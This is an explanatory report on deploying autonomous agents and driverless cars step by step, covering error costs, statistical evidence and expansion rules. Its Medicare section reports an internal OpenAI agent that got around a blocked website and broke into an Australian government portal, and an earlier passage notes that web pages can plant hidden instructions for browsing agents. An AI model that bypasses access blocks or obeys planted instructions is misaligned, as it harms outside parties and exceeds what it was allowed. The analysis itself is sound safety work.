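Security flaws are harder to contain because they may go unnoticed. Suppose an agent adds a page where customers can download their invoices. The tests confirm that each customer gets the right invoice, but nobody tests whether a customer can also open someone else's. The page may seem to work for months until a stranger copies all the invoices. Stein notes that mistakes by agents in live use have exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

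A few serious flaws can cost more than all the ordinary bugs. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a year and 5 per cent of them are faulty. At $206 each, those 500 faults cost $103,000. If one change in 5,000 also exposes customers' data, at $400,000 each time, the two exposures add $800,000 a year.

"Software" is therefore too broad to treat as a single deployment setting. A developer could let an agent work alone on separate copies of well-tested code, but require a person's approval before it changes login code or updates a live system. Before the agent changes stored data, the developer should make a backup that the agent can't delete.

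### Customer service, browsing, email and purchases

As agents move beyond software, they lose some of the protections that programmers take for granted.

| Task | How someone discovers a mistake | How someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a separate copy of code | Tests fail, usually within minutes | Discard the copy |
| Answering a question about a bill | The customer complains, if they realise the answer is wrong | Correct the answer or pay a refund |
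| Buying something | The user sees the order or the delivery | Cancel or return it, if the seller allows |
| Sending an email | The recipient replies, or nobody notices | Usually impossible |

Customer service is the closest to software. A company has records of past conversations to test an agent on, and can limit how much the agent refunds. But the customer is the one harmed by a wrong answer, and may never find out it was wrong. Companies can start by having agents sort requests, which Anthropic found they already do with a high degree of independence. If an agent sends a billing question to the wrong team, an employee can usually redirect it.

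An agent with a web browser can do almost anything its user could do online, so it is harder to limit than an agent with a tool that only looks up train times. Such general-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads in the tools study. Browsing also exposes the agent to instructions from strangers, because a web page can contain hidden instructions to send the user's data elsewhere. Stein suggests that future systems could base permissions on what the agent is doing as well as on which tool it uses. A browser agent might then be free to compare prices but need its user's approval to pay.

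Stein counted 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the newer ones handle cryptocurrency, which is a poor choice for early autonomy because a buyer usually can't reverse a mistaken payment, whereas a bank may be able to help reverse one made by credit card.

OpenAI has combined several of these powers in one consumer product, personal agents called Dots. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects, and can act without being asked. Even a simple errand can involve a hard decision. If a user with two contacts called Anna tells the agent to email Anna, the agent has to work out which one the user means.

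Asking the user to confirm each action would prevent many mistakes, but it isn't always worth the user's time. If checking takes five seconds and the user values their time at $20 an hour, each check costs about three cents. If the agent gets one purchase in 10,000 wrong, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $280. A personal agent could reorder coffee by itself but ask before it books a flight. For email, the agent needs to decide whether to ask based on what the message says, because a wrong dinner time does little harm but a medical letter sent to the wrong person could do a great deal.

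### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent caused harm somewhere nobody had intended it to act. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to Australia's parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

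OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised and confirmed that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. (An Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as 18 July, but OpenAI and the documents both put the breach in June.)

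The direct harm was small. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public. But the government closed the portal, which researchers used, and moved the data. It also set up a taskforce and a review. Australians therefore bore much of the burden of a mistake in a training and testing programme that they had never agreed to join.

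An agent looking up medical spending could do more harm than producing an incorrect report, because it could reach live websites and its task did not prevent it from attacking them. The hard decision came when a website blocked its access. The safe choice was to stop and report that the data weren't available, but the agent found a way around the block. A developer has to consider everything the agent can reach, because assessing only the requested task would have missed this danger.

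Slow detection and reporting also made the incident worse. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing a government address that takes security tips from the public. Staff there didn't see the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Throughout that time, someone with worse intentions could have found the same weakness.

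Over billions of runs, even very rare behaviour will occur. If an agent breaks into a real system once in every 500 million runs, a company that runs it two billion times should expect four break-ins. On 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI promised to track and disclose such behaviour, and included six reports from the previous six months. The reports can help other developers recognise similar faults, but they don't show how common the faults are, because OpenAI chose which examples to publish.

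Anthropic's study covers customers' use of agents and Stein's covers published tools, so neither would have counted this incident. A company also chooses a deployment setting when it trains an agent, even if it has no customers yet. If the agent only needs to practise research, the company can give it saved copies of websites and block its access to the real ones.

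## Deciding when to move to a harder setting

Once a system has done well in its first setting, its developer will want to move it to others, including some where hard decisions are more common. A good record in the easy setting is strong evidence that the system handles routine decisions well, but much weaker evidence about hard ones, because the system has faced so few of them.

### What a clean record proves

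Suppose a system errs on a share *p* of its hard decisions, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting *n* of them right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the chance of 100 correct decisions in a row is only 0.6 per cent, so a developer who sees such a run can be fairly sure that the true rate is lower. Statisticians usually draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent. The highest error rate that is still plausible then solves

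(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, a developer whose system has made 100 hard decisions without an error can say with 95 per cent confidence that it errs on no more than about 3 per cent of such decisions. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 decisions are too few to show that.

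Now suppose a driverless car covers a million miles without a mistake on any hard decision.

| | Easy setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| How often hard decisions arise | Every 10,000 miles | Every 100 miles |
| Hard decisions in a million miles | 100 | 10,000 |
| Highest plausible error rate | 3% | 0.03% |
| Mistakes per million miles at that rate | 3 | 3 |

In either setting, a million miles without such a mistake is good evidence that the car will make no more than about three per million miles on the same roads. But a million miles without a mistake in the easy setting rules out only error rates above 3 per cent of hard decisions, and at 3 per cent the car would make 300 mistakes per million miles in the harder setting. Those million miles provide only as much evidence about the harder setting as 10,000 miles driven there.

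A mediocre system can easily pass such a test. If it gets 1 per cent of hard decisions wrong, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles in the easy setting without a mistake. It would then make about 100 mistakes in its first million miles in the harder setting.

### Learning value against harm

In an easy setting, an autonomous system has few chances to make a serious mistake, which limits both the harm it does and what the developer learns. If a self-driving car errs on 1 per cent of hard decisions and each mistake costs $50,000, then 10,000 hard decisions cost an expected $5 million, whether the car faces them over one million miles or 100 million. The easy setting spreads these decisions over more miles, which gives the developer time to correct a fault after the first mistake instead of after the fiftieth.

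To make learning cheaper, the developer has to reduce the cost of each mistake. A supervisor who catches 95 of every 100 mistakes would cut the $5 million to $250,000, plus the supervisor's wages. Cruise wanted to learn faster in a hard city, but it lost this protection when it removed its drivers.

Settings where hard decisions are frequent and mistakes do little harm are also good places to learn, if the hard decisions resemble later ones. Handling thousands of confusing $40 claims should help a refund program with $4,000 claims. It offers less practice with skilled fraud, since few criminals would bother to forge a receipt for $40.

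### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove they were safe. In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously in six years.

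Real cars will have some crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out what a fleet with an imperfect record would need. The last column below uses the pace Waymo (2026) reported, more than 4 million miles a week.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed for injuries | Miles needed for deaths | Time for deaths at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, from a clean record | 3.9 million | 275 million | 16 months |
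| Its own rate, to within 20 per cent | 125 million | 8.8 billion | 42 years |
| A rate lower than people's, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 161 million | 11 billion | More than 50 years |

Susan Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety, Automotive Fleet reported. Waymo now drives that far in two and a half weeks. By the end of June 2026 it had analysed 271 million driverless miles in five cities, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That is close to the 275 million miles in the first row, which apply only to a fleet with no deaths.

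Data from larger fleets have largely settled whether they cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they already operate. Over 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo had 0.02 crashes per million miles that caused serious injury or death, compared with 0.22 for human drivers. That was still too few miles to analyse deaths separately, but a large improvement takes fewer miles to prove than a small one. If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would give a good chance of showing that it was safer. At Waymo's pace, that would take less than three years.

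Even a large fleet has little evidence about its safety in a setting it has only just entered. Waymo left freeways out of its comparison because it had driven so few miles on them. Freeway safety would also take longer to assess, because people have fewer fatal crashes per mile there. If people have 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million freeway miles, a fleet would need to drive 600 million freeway miles without one to show that it is at least as safe. If a tenth of Waymo's driving were on freeways, that would take about 29 years.

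### When the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that future cases resemble past ones. Each assumption is often false.

If a car meets 100 hard decisions at only 20 roadworks, and does the same thing each time it returns to a site, the developer has 20 independent trials, so the highest plausible error rate is about 14 per cent, not 3. Counting sites, causes or customers instead of decisions usually gives a more realistic sample size.

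The system also changes with each software version. Waymo pools crashes from all versions, because splitting them would leave too few miles to analyse. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a developer needs to know whether the latest version is worse than the last. If Waymo released new software once a month, each version would have about 12 injury crashes at the average rate. A version that was a third worse would have about 16, but a version no worse than average would also have 16 or more about one month in six, by chance. Each version would average well under one serious-injury crash, which is too few to compare versions.

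The hardest assumption to check is that cases in a new place resemble the old ones. The table gives Waymo's injury crashes per million miles to December 2025.

| Area | Waymo | People | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 80% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |

People had 3.8 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo had only 1.3 times as many. A developer that scaled up the Phoenix rate by the human ratio would have expected 2.2 crashes per million miles in San Francisco, nearly three times the actual figure. Los Angeles was worst for Waymo though not for people, which fits the idea that hardness depends on the system. (With about 40 crashes or fewer in each area, chance may explain some of this.)

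IIHS found the opposite, a much smaller reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix. Its data are older and include crashes without injuries, while Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. So even in two cities that Waymo has served for years, whether its advantage over human drivers is larger or smaller in the harder city depends on the measure. A developer that has driven only in the easier city can't expect to predict its results in the harder one with any precision.

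Some conditions may be missing from the record altogether. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. In September 2026 it began opening its service to the public in Denver (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver does get snow, and although Waymo may have other evidence about driving in it, its crash record from elsewhere provides almost none.

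### Getting evidence before the move

A developer can collect trials much faster by staging hard events on a closed course than by waiting for them to arise in an easy setting. If one hard event arises every 10,000 miles, staging 300 of them gives as many trials as driving 3 million miles. But staff choose the staged events and may make them simpler than those on the street. The trials therefore bound the error rate only for staged events, which may be lower than the rate for real ones.

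Simulation is even faster, and it works best when it starts from a real event. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix with an operator at the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo ran the car's software in simulation from that moment to see what the car would have done. If the car's simulated path crossed someone else's, a second model estimated whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time.

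Simulations indicated that more than 99.9 per cent of takeovers would have ended without contact if the operator had not intervened. The rest added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 that actually happened. Five of the eight most serious events took place only in simulation, because an operator had prevented them on the road, so a developer that counted only real collisions would have missed them. But the models gave each driver a single fixed reaction, when a real driver might have been looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues call such results informative but not definitive.

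Waymo has also recreated in simulation fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but a set of human crashes can't include those that only a machine would cause.

A developer can also run a system alongside the people doing the work, giving it the same information and recording its decisions without showing them to anyone who is deciding. Suppose a shop tests its refund program this way on 10,000 large claims while clerks settle them. If the program and the clerks disagree on 300, reviewers can study those and a sample of the rest, in case both made the same mistake. This works well for refunds or X-rays, where one decision seldom changes the next case, but badly for driving and trading, where decisions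 affect what happens next. If the program would have braked and the driver didn't, nobody can observe how the car behind would have responded. Similarly, the test can't show how a trading program's orders would have moved the price, because they were never sent.

Supervised work in the harder setting provides the best evidence, because the cases are real and the system has to deal with the results of its own decisions. But the supervisor may step in before the system decides, which weakens the evidence. Supervised work is also expensive, so it makes sense to find the obvious faults first with staged tests and simulation.

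### Rules for expanding

The developer should write down what evidence it needs before it sees the results. Suppose the harder setting involves 10,000 hard decisions a year, and the developer will accept at most ten mistakes on them. It then has to show an error rate below 0.1 per cent, which takes 3,000 independent trials without a mistake on cases like those in the new setting. If it allows one mistake in the trials, it needs about 4,700 of them, and if it allows two, it needs about 6,300.

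Allowing a few mistakes is often better than demanding perfection. A good system that errs on 0.03 per cent of hard decisions has only a 41 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 3,000 such decisions, but a 71 per cent chance of making no more than two in 6,300. The developer must choose the number of trials in advance, because a bad system will sometimes pass by luck if testing continues until the results look good.

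The first step into the new setting should be small enough that the developer can afford the highest plausible error rate. After *n* clean trials that rate is 3/*n*, so a developer who will risk an average of *m* mistakes can allow

*m* × *n*/3

more hard decisions. After 3,000 clean trials, it can allow 10,000 if it will risk ten mistakes, but only 1,000 if it will risk one. When mistakes are expensive, expansion therefore has to be slow, even if nothing has gone wrong so far. European rules for trading algorithms follow similar reasoning when they call for cautious limits on a program that has already succeeded elsewhere. Utah's plan to review Doctronic's early renewals more closely than later ones also expands in steps.

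Waymo checks each new version of its system against written acceptance criteria, and a separate *safety case* sets out the evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. These checks are sensible, but the software that drove into closed freeway lanes had presumably passed them. A developer also needs to decide in advance what would make it return to an easier setting.

| What happens | Response |
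|---|---|
| A mistake exceeds the loss ceiling, or would have with slightly worse luck | Stop every copy that could repeat it |
| A mistake recurs after the developer thought it had fixed it | Leave the setting until new tests cover the fault |
| Mistakes are more frequent than the developer predicted | Stop expanding and investigate |
| Requests for help outrun the helpers | Run fewer copies |

To decide how many mistakes should trigger a pause, the developer has to weigh false alarms against delay in responding to a real problem. If it expects one mistake a month on average, it will see three or more by chance in about one month in 12, and four or more in about one month in 50. It should pause at three if mistakes are serious, and could wait for four if they are minor and pausing is expensive.

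Anyone monitoring the system should be able to pause it without asking a manager. Restarting it should require the agreement of someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. The developer should also rehearse the pause, because stopping can do damage too. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and Knight Capital made its losses worse by removing its new code.

After each software update, the developer should repeat its tests of hard decisions and release the new version to a few copies first. Old cases are useful for checking that a known fault hasn't returned, but a version tuned on them will score too well. Schwall and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating each takeover with the software running at the time, since later versions had learned from those events. A developer can also avoid it by keeping some cases from its engineers.

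Outside checks may take longer to catch a bad version. In *Rise of the machines*, the full study behind IIHS's figures, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) warn that people judging crash reports one by one can't keep up as fleets grow. They also limit their results to the vehicles they studied.

### Pressure to expand early

A company can look ready for a harder setting because it has been lucky. Suppose ten companies have systems that each get 1 per cent of hard decisions wrong. After each system has made 100 hard decisions, three or four companies will have a perfect record. Those companies will find it easiest to persuade investors and regulators to let them expand, although their systems are no better than the others'.

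A company can also see the costs of waiting more easily than the benefits. A month's delay appears in its accounts as lost fares, but nobody can point to a crash that the delay prevented. Each month without an incident makes more testing look like a waste of money, even if the system has faced only a few hard decisions.

Waymo's recent expansion has been quick. In Dallas, it began with people on an interest list in February 2026 and carried nearly 150,000 riders before opening to everyone on 4 August, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Opening San Diego and Tampa to everyone took about six weeks, from Compton's report on 2 September to 14 October. Later that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

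This doesn't show that Waymo moved too early. Experience in one city should shorten the work in the next, and its injury record on city streets is excellent. But an interest list only limits the number of trips and doesn't make the streets easier to drive. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars faced enough hard decisions in six weeks to justify opening the service to everyone. Waymo could help them judge by publishing how many hard decisions of each kind its cars had faced before each step.

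### The cost of waiting

Too much caution can also lead to injuries. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking them all off the road for six months would allow about 23 such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument is strong where the cars are safer, but in a new setting the developer doesn't yet know whether they are.

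Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its system would prevent 20 serious injuries a year in a harder setting, and a 20 per cent chance that it would cause 50. The table compares four plans over the first year, assuming that the developer can learn which of these is true in the time given and that supervisors prevent any harm during the test.

| Plan | If the system is safer | If it is more dangerous | Average injuries prevented |
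|---|---|---|---|
| Expand fully and stay | 20 prevented | 50 caused | 6 |
| Test under supervision for six months, then expand if safe | 10 prevented | None caused | 8 |
| Expand fully, but withdraw after three months if dangerous | 20 prevented | 12.5 caused | 13.5 |
| Expand to a tenth of full size for three months, then fully if safe | 15.5 prevented | 1.25 caused | 12.2 |

Expanding immediately is more than twice as beneficial if the developer can later retreat. Starting at a tenth of full size slightly reduces the average benefit but cuts the harm from a dangerous system by 90%. Kalra and Paddock also favour pilot studies, with regulations that change as results come in, because they expect some uncertainty to remain however much a developer tests beforehand.

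A smaller start also produces less data. In the table, a dangerous system at a tenth of full size would injure only about one person in its three months, and a safe system might also be in a crash that injures someone. The developer therefore can't rely on injuries to decide whether to continue, and has to count near misses and mistakes that did no harm.
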